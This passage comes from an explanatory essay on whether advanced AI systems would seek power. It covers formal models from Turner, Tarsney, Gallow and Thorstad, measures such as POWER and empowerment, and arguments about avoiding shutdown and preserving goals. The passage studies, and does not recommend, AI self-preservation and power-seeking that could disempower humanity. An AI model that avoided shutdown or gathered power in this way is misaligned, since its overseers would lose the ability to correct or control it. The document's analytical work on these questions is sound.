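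These examples make it plausible that a robust plan need not involve seizing what people need, but they offer limited reassurance. A system that wanted to guarantee a chip-producing economy might need considerable influence over it, and microbes that can survive in any environment would presumably survive on earth too. People can also upset a plan. Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge that a system might turn to aggressive measures if it saw people as a genuine threat to its survival, or if it needed great quantities of a raw material that people also need. But a system without a body might want people around to trade with, and one that relies on electricity and the internet might find a takeover much harder than a simpler plan.

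They call their conclusion "power-seeking agnosticism". They think people should be agnostic about how far a system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence until someone specifies its goal and how it could robustly reach that goal. This position is compatible with considerable alarm, since they put the probability that an advanced system would seek power in this way at 25 per cent.

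Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion about the mathematical model of Turner and colleagues. An agent that seeks power in the model's sense might be putting itself in the best position to save the whales or drink green tea. The amount of power matters too. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild way of pursuing power, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also asks which empirical claims must hold for AI systems' gain in power to lead to people's loss of it.

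### Is it trivially true that power is useful?

Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" is close to a truism for goal-robust power, since an agent obviously benefits from being well placed to reach its goal. But the remark is often false for resource control. The would-be baseball player, for example, is worse off as president.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects to definitions of power that make it too easy to show that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, more of it is bound to be useful. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, and nobody should expect an advanced AI system to pursue either. This definition also makes power depend on the agent's ends, so someone who does not know those ends cannot tell what power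 would look like for that agent, and has no reason to assume that the agent's gain would be humanity's loss.

If we instead define power as having more options, the claim is no longer trivial, but Gallow doubts that it is always true. A longer menu takes longer to read, and a diner may reasonably prefer a short, well-chosen one. An agent with more options than others may also attract resentment and competition that damage its relationships.

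Gallow notes that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them, just as Thorstad would not rob a bank. Being a billionaire might be useful to Gallow, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might fail anyway. Carlsmith similarly observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but that it would make little sense for most of them to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company. He uses the example to defend the claim that agents tend to seek power, since it suggests that people do so when power is easy to get.

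A very capable AI system might then seek much more power than people do, because the drawbacks of getting it would be smaller. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small for an unfamiliar system is already assuming something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as effort or lost time. But another drawback of seeking power is the risk of failure, and a more capable system should fail less often at most things it attempts, whatever it wants.

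Carlsmith describes the claim that AI systems with problematic goals would tend to seek power as empirical. In the world as it is, money, energy, infrastructure and social influence are useful for a wide variety of objectives. The claim is not true by definition, because a system could have problematic goals and plan strategically without seeking power. He imagines one that runs an electricity grid and plans to supply only one of the two towns it should serve, but never considers plans that would increase its own influence. He suspects that such a system would be hard to build, because it would have to keep ignoring a useful means that its model of the world enabled it to recognise.

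Tarsney replies more formally to the charge of triviality. He defines power by the options an agent has, whatever its goals, so he has to prove that agents would want it. He concedes that the proofs are fairly elementary, but they imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to get power.

Suppose an agent can expect a utility of at most 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it stays in its present position. It can also try to reach a more powerful position, where it could expect 0.8. If the attempt fails, which has probability p, the agent is left with 0.2. Trying has an expected utility of 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p, which is more than 0.6 as long as p is less than one third. If the more powerful position were worth 0.61 instead, trying would be rational only with a chance of failure below about 2.4 per cent.

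The strength of Tarsney's conclusion depends on what the more powerful position adds. Suppose the airport traveller could keep everything she has and also get a ticket to a city she has no wish to visit. She would have more options, but she would take no risk to get the ticket, though someone who loved the city might. For additions of this kind, Tarsney can prove only that an agent with unknown goals may be willing to take a risk. Other additions improve the agent's chances whatever its goals are, as money, energy or computing power might do in an idealised case. Any expected utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others would accept a small enough risk to get these.

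This answers part of Gallow's charge. Birthday candles add something few agents care about, while all-purpose resources help with nearly any goal, and Tarsney can distinguish the two without knowing what the agent wants. An observer can also use his results to predict that an agent will give something up for power, not only that it would be glad to have it. But the results guarantee only that the agent will take some sufficiently small risk for power, and how small depends on goals the observer doesn't know.

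Tarsney's results also require the more powerful position to include everything the agent could do in the other one. He admits that real agents will rarely if ever face such a choice, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He compares his results to the theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off, which is instructive even though information is almost never free. The cheque across the street comes close to meeting the requirement, but the presidency does not, because a new president gives up privacy and any hope of a baseball career. Tarsney's results therefore do not tell an observer how an agent with unknown goals would choose in that case.

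The losses in these results are also losses by the agent's own standards, so harm to a stranger may not count. Tarsney's assumptions can hold both for an agent that would sacrifice other people for a better position and for one that would sacrifice only its own comfort.

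## How can options and power be measured?

Russell could compare two people's power only when one of them achieved everything the other did and more. Defining power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes raises the same difficulty, because each person's range may include outcomes that the other's lacks. Economists and computer scientists have since proposed several measures, which differ mainly in how they treat options that are nearly alike and how much they assume about what the agent might want.

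### Counting options

Economists who study freedom of choice start from a menu, a set of options from which a person will later pick one. The usual problem, as Ryan (2012) describes it in *Freedom*, is to rank all the menus that can be made from a finite list of alternatives by how much freedom of opportunity they offer. The ranking leaves out "negative freedoms", such as freedom from interference by other people.

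The simplest way to rank menus is to count the items on them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank menus in this way:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
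- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The example of the woman who may open a bakery, study abroad or join her sister shows why. By the first axiom, a menu with only the bakery offers as much freedom as a menu with only the university. Independence lets us add the sister's town to both, so "bakery or sister" offers as much freedom as "university or sister". The same reasoning makes all pairs equal. By the second axiom, "bakery or university" offers more freedom than "bakery" alone, and adding the sister's town to both shows that all three plans together offer more than a pair. Repeating these steps for longer menus shows that only the number of items matters.

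Counting the options on a menu ignores how good they are. By this measure, a choice among three illnesses offers as much freedom as a choice among three holidays. That may be acceptable in a measure of freedom, which need not also measure welfare, but it makes the count a poor guide to which menu a person would want.

Counting also treats near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose the woman can rent either of two identical shops on the same street. The two shops count as two options, just as the bakery and the university do, although most people would say that the bakery and the university offer her much more choice. The independence axiom causes this problem. The university alone ties with the second shop alone, but the tie no longer seems right once we add the first shop to both menus, because the second shop duplicates the first.

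Some economists have proposed comparing the range of menus instead, meaning how different their most distant items are. But range and number can conflict. A choice between a bakery and a monastery has a wider range but fewer items than a choice among ten trades in one town, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the two. Others count only the items whose removal would reduce the person's freedom. That avoids counting the second shop, but it relies on a prior judgement about which items matter and gives a consistent ranking only in special cases.

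### Valuing options by future tastes

Most people like to keep their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes. A person who knows exactly what she will want has no use for anything on a menu except her favourite item.

Kreps assumed that a person never considers a menu worse than a part of it. She may strictly prefer two menus combined to either of them alone, which someone sure of her tastes would never do. He also assumed that if an extra item adds no value to a menu, it still adds none after the menu has grown. He proved that a person whose ranking of menus meets these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. To value a menu, she finds the best item for each taste she might have and adds up the utilities of these items, giving more weight to the more likely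 tastes.

Suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to wake up next year wanting to bake, to study or to be near her family. The plan that fits her taste will have a utility of 9, and each of the others 3. Having only the bakery as an option is then worth (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5. Having the bakery and the university is worth (9 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 7, and having all three plans is worth 9. A second, identical bakery adds nothing, because it is as good as the first under every taste. If the second bakery had a slightly better oven, it would add a little.

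This method needs a list of tastes, but a person's choices among menus do not determine that list uniquely. For example, if we halve the probability of one taste and double all its utilities, every menu keeps the same value. Economists later showed that we can identify the tastes much more precisely if we also ask people to rank menus of lotteries. The number of different tastes that a person's choices reveal then indicates how uncertain she is about her future.

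An observer who does not know an agent's goals can use the same method. The observer can list the goals the agent might have, work out how well the agent could achieve each one from its current position, and average the results.

### Average value across goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formula. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn to act so as to collect reward. In such a process an agent is always in one of a finite number of states. It chooses an action, moves to another state, perhaps by chance, and receives the reward attached to each state it visits. They wrote their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

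POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward for being there.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted in the best possible way for its rewards.
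- E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives this reward whatever it does next. Future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). The factor (1 − γ) / γ divides by this sum, which converts the total into an average per step. Otherwise, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

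The formula becomes simple when the agent can move in one step to any of n end states, where it stays forever. The agent goes to the end state with the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step. Its total is the highest reward times γ / (1 − γ), and the factor in the formula cancels the γ / (1 − γ). POWER is therefore the average value of the highest of the n rewards.

Suppose that each end state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On average, n such numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest lies 1 / (n + 1) below 1. POWER with n end states is then n / (n + 1), which is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two, and 3/4 for three. The second end state adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and the tenth only 1/110.

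An agent that has shut down for good has only one state left, but its POWER is 1/2, not 0. It can no longer influence anything, but it might happen to be in a state that is good by its own standards. POWER therefore combines control with luck, and in this case the amount above 1/2 better indicates how much the agent's own choices contribute.

### More options for most goals

The figures above depend on the assumption about random rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for most goals, whatever probabilities the observer starts with. They proved that, for most reward functions in a particular sense of "most", a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer.

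In one example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down, and it can never come back. Shutting down leaves it in a single state. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot or walk between them. In the left-hand room, it cannot stay at the upper spot and must step back to the lower one each time. The agent can therefore do the equivalent of anything in the left-hand room if it goes right, and it can also stay at the upper spot.

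With random rewards as before, the lower spot on the right has a POWER of 2/3, and shutdown has 1/2. The lower spot on the left falls between them, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper spot can be there only every other step.

To judge what holds for most goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every version made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose both spots on the left have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. The left-hand room is then better, but swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right-hand room better. Each version that favours the left has its own counterpart that favours the right, so the right-hand room is better in at least as many versions as the left-hand room. For some sets of rewards, it is better in more.

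They proved a similar result about behaviour. If the agent cannot reach either room in any other way, going right is optimal in at least as many versions as going left, at every discount rate. They also proved that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time will not end up in any one particular state. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is one particular state. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of others within reach, so most goals favour survival, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

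"Most" may mean only a modest majority. If the rewards of all the states are independent and uniformly distributed, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, going right is best with a probability of about 47 per cent, going left 29 per cent, and shutting down 24 per cent. Most such agents would therefore avoid shutdown, but almost a quarter would choose it.

POWER also does not always predict what an agent will do. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3. Moving to the state with more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it, while an agent's choice depends only on whether its own goal benefits.

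The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. Some choice of lottery tickets would win the jackpot, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer therefore has the power to win. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can go to one of two junctions. The left one leads to two end states that are easy to find. The right one leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by one particular action among an astronomical number of useless ones. By the formula, the right-hand junction gives the agent more power, with 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that has not found the two hidden actions can reach only one end state from there, so in practice its power is 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on what the agent would actually do for each goal, given what it knows.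 This version is more realistic, but measuring it requires knowing how competent the agent is as well as how its surroundings work.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that does not refer to rewards or goals. Suppose an observer sees only the state of the world some steps after an agent acts. If the agent's actions greatly affect that state, the observer can infer a lot about them from it. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the later state could carry about the agent's actions. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

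In a world without chance, an agent that can reach n different states has an empowerment of log₂ n bits. A woman who can enrol at any of eight universities has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she can instead only enter one of eight admission lotteries, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, she stays at home nine times out of ten, and an observer who finds her there learns nothing about which lottery she entered. Her empowerment is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 bits. Empowerment therefore reflects her control over the outcome as well as the number of options, which is eight in both cases.

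For an agent that can choose freely among n end states, the two measures compare as follows, with independent uniform rewards for POWER:

| End states within reach | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 3 |

Empowerment, unlike POWER, is zero for an agent that has shut down. Doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit of empowerment, however many there already are. If an agent with a million end states to choose from gains a second million, its empowerment rises by one bit, but its POWER rises by less than one part in a million because it is already near its maximum.

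Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and the answer can depend on that choice. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values for odd and even numbers of steps, so it has no long-run value. Empowerment can also miss differences in how the agent gets to a state. Suppose an agent can be in either of two places on Tuesday and on Wednesday. It has four possible itineraries if it can choose each day's place independently, but only two if Tuesday's place determines Wednesday's. Its empowerment is one bit for each day in both cases. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adjust the measure by counting whole itineraries.

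Empowerment can be estimated without a list of goals, so it is convenient for judging agents on tasks that nobody has scored. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applied it to programs that use a language model to act step by step. The paper reported that estimated empowerment correlated strongly with success at text games, web browsing and using software tools, and that actions with high empowerment marked pivotal moments in a run. This suggests that the ability to influence one's surroundings goes along with success at particular tasks in these settings, but it does not establish that the agents seek that ability.

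### Splitting one state into many

Measures that rely on the number of states also have the problem of the two identical shops. Thorstad uses this problem to criticize the argument that agents would avoid shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

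If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem of Turner and colleagues, going there is optimal for most reward functions. With 100 Dreamland states and independent uniform rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would go there for about 97 per cent of reward functions. Yet the only difference outside the agent is that it counts sheep in Dreamland where the earlier agent did nothing.

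Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it. If they reply that a clever agent would see that these states are much the same and value them about equally, they can no longer base their argument on the number of states. Shutdown might also be a single state only because somebody chose to represent it as one.

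The better reply seems to be that the Dreamland states are much the same. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland has POWER of 1/2, just like shutdown. But an observer then has to judge which differences between states agents are likely to care about. That judgement need not favour shutdown. Many goals concern the world outside the agent, and an agent that can still act there can make differences that matter to far more of these goals than the number of sheep it has counted does. So the conclusion that most agents would avoid shutdown can survive the objection, but it then rests on a claim about the content of their goals that the theorem does not supply.

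Thorstad also questions whether reassigned rewards reveal anything about a real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives us a person who would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reassignments that lead to crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system that has learned to prefer shutdown to harming people may not be a lucky exception among many possible systems.

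Turner and colleagues had recognised that some versions of a reward function are more likely than others because designers try to give their systems good rewards, but they argued that versions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theorem to decision procedures that are not optimal but can be redirected to many different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner noted that useful methods of training AI systems often have this property. He also derived a lower bound on the tendency to seek power, and this bound rises with the amount of power at stake. The extension makes the result relevant to more realistic systems, but it still concerns the share of settings that lead to power-seeking. Finding out how often training would arrive at one of those settings would require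 studying training itself.

### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney tried to avoid assumptions about rewards over time and about the agent's surroundings. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one outcome, and it may rank the outcomes in any way. He evaluates a position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it.

With three outcomes, one can draw these lotteries as points in a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. A position corresponds to the region of lotteries the agent can reach from it. If the agent can choose randomly between two lotteries, with any odds, it can also reach every point on the line between them, so the region has no dents or holes.

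An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals imagines that its utilities came from a random process. Tarsney requires three things of this process. It must not favour any outcome over another, it must not rule out any range of utility functions, and it must have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He calls an expected utility maximiser with utilities of this kind a random agent. He then compares positions in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose between a stronger and a weaker one:

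| Relation | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery of the weaker position, and others besides | Chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | Every lottery of the weaker position, and room to move a little in every direction from each of them | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The lotteries of the weaker position with the outcomes relabelled, and others besides | Chooses it at least half the time |
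| Permuted interiority | The relabelled lotteries, and room to move a little in every direction from each of them | Chooses it more often than not |

The result for inclusion holds because extra lotteries never leave an agent worse off, and for any extra lottery, some agents prefer it to everything in the smaller region. The result for interiority holds because an agent in the stronger position can always start from its favourite lottery in the weaker position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes therefore gains. The next section explains how survival and new information roughly fit these two relations.

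The two permuted relations reflect the idea that power should not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. On this view, a woman who can choose between the bakery and the university is as powerful as one who can choose between the university and her sister's town. Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom applies the same idea to menus with one item.

Relabelling outcomes weakens what one can prove. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of the bakery, 1/3 of the university and 1/6 of the sister's town. Going down allows a choice between two lotteries, which give these outcomes chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the bakery and the university, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two from going down, so going down is more powerful by permuted inclusion. But compared with going up, both lotteries from going down only shift probability from the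 bakery to the university. Anyone who prefers the university would go down even without the second lottery, and anyone who prefers the bakery would go up even with it. A random agent is equally likely to go up or down, so the extra option doesn't change the prediction.

Permuted interiority excludes such cases because the additional lotteries must extend in every direction. For example, one position might give the woman a 60 per cent chance of the bakery and a 20 per cent chance of each of her other plans. A second might give her a 60 per cent chance of her sister's town and a 20 per cent chance of each of the others, and also let her move up to five percentage points from any plan to any other. A stranger should think she is more likely to choose the second position. He cannot be certain, because she will choose the first if she cares only about the bakery.

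### Why there is no complete ranking

Even permuted interiority leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proved that, without further assumptions about the agent's goals, no measure can give every position a number so that a random agent is never more likely to choose the lower-numbered of two positions than the higher-numbered one.

His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with three outcomes. In the veto position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. In the boost position, the agent can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the other two.

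An easily pleased agent gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. In the veto position, it eliminates the bad outcome and its expected utility is 1. In the boost position, it raises the probability of one good outcome to 3/5 while the other has a probability of 1/5, so its expected utility is 4/5 and it prefers the veto. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost, so it prefers the boost.

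Tarsney's requirements allow a random process that nearly always produces agents very close to the easily pleased agent, and another that nearly always produces agents very close to the hard-to-please agent. A complete ranking must place the veto at least as high as the boost, or vice versa. Either way, one of these two processes would produce agents that nearly always choose against the ranking. An observer who does not know which process produced an agent therefore cannot rely on the ranking.

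Whether an agent prefers the veto or the boost depends on how much it values its middle outcome. If its best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst 0, and the middle one m, then the veto is worth (1 + m) / 2 and the boost (3 + m) / 5, so the agent prefers the veto if m is more than 1/3. The veto rules out the worst outcome, while the boost makes the best one more likely. If the woman would be almost as happy studying as baking, and dreads only moving in with her sister, she should take the veto.

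Tarsney suggests a natural candidate for a complete measure, but it has this problem. The measure takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages these probabilities. With three outcomes there are eight sets, counting the empty one. The average is 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost, so the veto has more power by this measure, but every hard-to-please agent would choose the boost.

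The average used by Turner and colleagues does give a complete ranking, because it assumes particular probabilities for the agent's goals. If the utilities of the three outcomes are independent and uniform, an agent's expected utility is on average 0.625 in the veto position and 0.6 in the boost position, and two thirds of agents prefer the veto. Other probabilities could reverse this ranking. The proof is therefore about what an observer can infer without evidence about the agent's goals. Someone with good evidence about the goals a particular kind of training produces might well be able to rank the two positions. The proof matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would favour doing so.

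### Using the measures as goals for AI systems

Some researchers want to build measures of power into the goals of AI systems, either to limit the systems' own power or to increase people's. Turner developed a method called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its assigned task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. A factory robot that broke expensive equipment would lose many of these abilities, so the penalty discourages breakage even if nobody thought to forbid it. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, which should discourage the agent from collecting power it does not need. The method produced cautious behaviour even when the other tasks were random, first in small grid-like environments and later in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of living and dying cells. But Turner does not claim that the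 method reliably prevents power-seeking.

Other researchers have asked AI systems to increase a person's empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces empowerment with a measure based on the goals people might have, and has the system favour actions that increase this measure without always choosing the one that increases it most. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published a year later with a similar measure, objects that empowerment ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals, and gives no way to combine the power of several people. Increasing only one person's empowerment can harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised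 the sum of the two instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but across all the layouts the user earned less reward.

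## Do survival, resources, knowledge and stable goals all come down to power?

Tarsney's inclusion and interiority relations can be used to test whether the items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists are forms of power. An item increases an agent's power if it leaves the agent with every lottery it had before and adds others. The proofs about power then explain why nearly any agent would want that item. Stable goals are the hardest item to classify as power, because an agent can lose its goals and still have all its options.

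### Survival

An agent that no longer exists cannot influence anything, so its only remaining lottery is whatever will happen without it. Tarsney assumes that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. On that assumption, survival satisfies inclusion and usually interiority.

Suppose a campaigner lives beside a marsh that the council may protect, drain for housing or turn into a car park. If she died tomorrow, the chances of these outcomes would be 30, 50 and 20 per cent. They would be the same if she lived but did nothing. But she could also write letters, organise her neighbours or lobby for the builders, and so move a few percentage points from any outcome to any other. Whatever she wants for the marsh, she can do a little better alive. There can be an exception when the chances after her death are already at the limit of what she could bring about. For example, if the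 council had already protected the marsh for good, and that was all she wanted, her death would not set back her goal.

The idealisation is that being dead and doing nothing have the same effects. But if the campaigner's life insurance would pay for a nature reserve, dying would have an effect that staying at home would not. An agent may also care about its own death, like the machine Gallow imagines whose only goal is to destroy itself.

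Staying alive adds little to an agent's power if it leaves the agent nothing to do. In another of Gallow's examples, a machine can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow argues that a machine with random desires is much more likely to start by playing than by taking the safe option, because many more of its possible plans begin with playing. He uses the example to show that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. This seems to support reducing survival to power, since the machine risks its life to get further choices.

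Even if survival is a form of power, a machine's other goals may give it stronger reasons not to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that one must therefore explain how the machine weighs conflicting goals. A program that wants to book cheap trips and obey its user could book more trips if it stayed on, but stopping the user from switching it off would be disobedient.

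### Knowledge

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan rents a market stall for a day and can bring either ice cream or soup. Ice cream sells out only on a warm day and soup only on a cold one. The chance of a warm day is 60 per cent, so she has a 60 per cent chance of selling out with ice cream and a 40 per cent chance with soup. If she chooses between them at random, she can get any chance in between.

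Now suppose she can look at a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the weather. If she follows it, her chance of selling out is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 80 per cent. If she does the opposite, it is 20 per cent. She can also ignore the forecast and keep her earlier chances. Her range has grown from 40–60 per cent to 20–80 per cent, so the forecast would help her even if she wanted the stall to fail.

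A forecast that is right only 55 per cent of the time would not help, because following it would give her a 55 per cent chance of selling out, which is worse than always bringing ice cream. It would do no harm either, because she could ignore it and her range would still be 40–60 per cent.

Tarsney makes the same argument for any number of actions. An agent that learns something before it acts faces a chance event and then the choice it would have faced anyway. If it takes the same action whatever it learns, it gets the lottery it would have had without the information. Learning first may therefore add to the lotteries the agent can choose from, but cannot remove any.

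The argument assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the information and can carry out the plan of ignoring what it learns. Gallow describes a case in which an agent cannot carry out that plan. Sia, his name for a superintelligent machine with unknown desires, wants only paperclips in this case. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong studied Sia's program to find out whether it would later hand over one paperclip. If the answer was yes, the predictor put 100 paperclips aside for Sia. Before choosing whether to hand over the one paperclip, Sia may give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

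Suppose Sia always takes whichever action would be the best news about how many paperclips it will get. If it does not know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so indicates that the 100 are waiting. If it knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip only loses one, so it will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen the refusal. Sia therefore expects no paperclips if it hears the prediction, and 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 if it gives up 90 to avoid hearing it.

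An agent that could stick to a plan, which philosophers call a resolute agent, would do better. It would hear the prediction for free, still hand over one paperclip and end up with 99. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will choose and plans around that. Free information can take an option away from a sophisticated agent, because its later self will act on what it knows, but not from a resolute one. Gallow's case needs a predictor whom the agent cannot surprise, so it does little to weaken the claim that knowledge usually adds to power.

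### Resources, technology and self-improvement

Resources satisfy interiority if having more of them raises an agent's chance of reaching any end it might have. Suppose another 10,000 euros would raise the chance that the woman's bakery thrives from 60 to 70 per cent, the chance that she finishes a degree from 70 to 80, and the chance that she settles happily near her sister from 90 to 95. The money helps her whichever of these she wants. Tarsney considers the connection between resources and power more tenuous than the ones for survival and information, because real resources rarely help with everything. If the university kept its free places for students without savings, the money would still help with the bakery and with settling near her sister, but it might rule out the degree.

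In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts the stronger claim that nearly any agent has a reason to gather resources on an extreme scale. He assumes that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Every agent would have a reason to press a magic button that immediately achieved one of its goals with each press. Showing that gathering extreme resources is like pressing this button requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that both undermine the claim.

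Sharadin's doubt is about gathering resources, so it is compatible with Tarsney's argument about an agent that already has them. If Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, as Gallow imagines, stopping to collect resources would delay the delivery.

Technology resembles other resources, since it lets an agent do more with what it has. Tarsney treats cognitive improvement as a way of getting more information out of existing evidence. Technology and cognitive improvement therefore both count as power, under the same idealisations. But Gallow notes that an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so improving itself may leave more to chance. An improvement might also change the agent's final goals.

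### Can an agent lose its goals and keep its power?

Suppose the woman with three plans most wants to study. She gives the university a utility of 9 and the other two plans 3 each. A drug would make her want the bakery most. It would not affect her savings, passport or skills, and she could still enrol. Her power, measured without regard to her goals, is therefore the same with or without the drug. But if she takes it, she will open the bakery, which she valued at only 3 before taking it. So she has a good reason to refuse the drug even though it would not take away any of her options.

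Tarsney's framework leaves out such cases because he makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their utilities will not change. He values a position by the best lottery available there, but an agent can count on getting that lottery only if its later self will still want it.

Stable goals could still come down to power if we define the woman's power as what her present self can bring about, and treat her later self as part of the world. Her present self can still have any of the three plans if she refuses the drug, but only the bakery if she takes it. The drug then reduces her power, so by inclusion she has a reason to refuse it. But to judge her power, an observer must now know which goal will guide her later choices, as well as her means and surroundings.

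Keeping one's goals is not always the best way to achieve them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always choose to honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for convergent goals rely only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. While it still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

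A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she does not press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she is not neglecting any goal she has. The critic argues that she was still irrational on the first day, because she wanted a blue wall then and made a choice that would prevent it.

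Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure that it will lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal it still has. The critic replies that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent eventually fails, and that keeping the goal was a necessary means to painting the wall.

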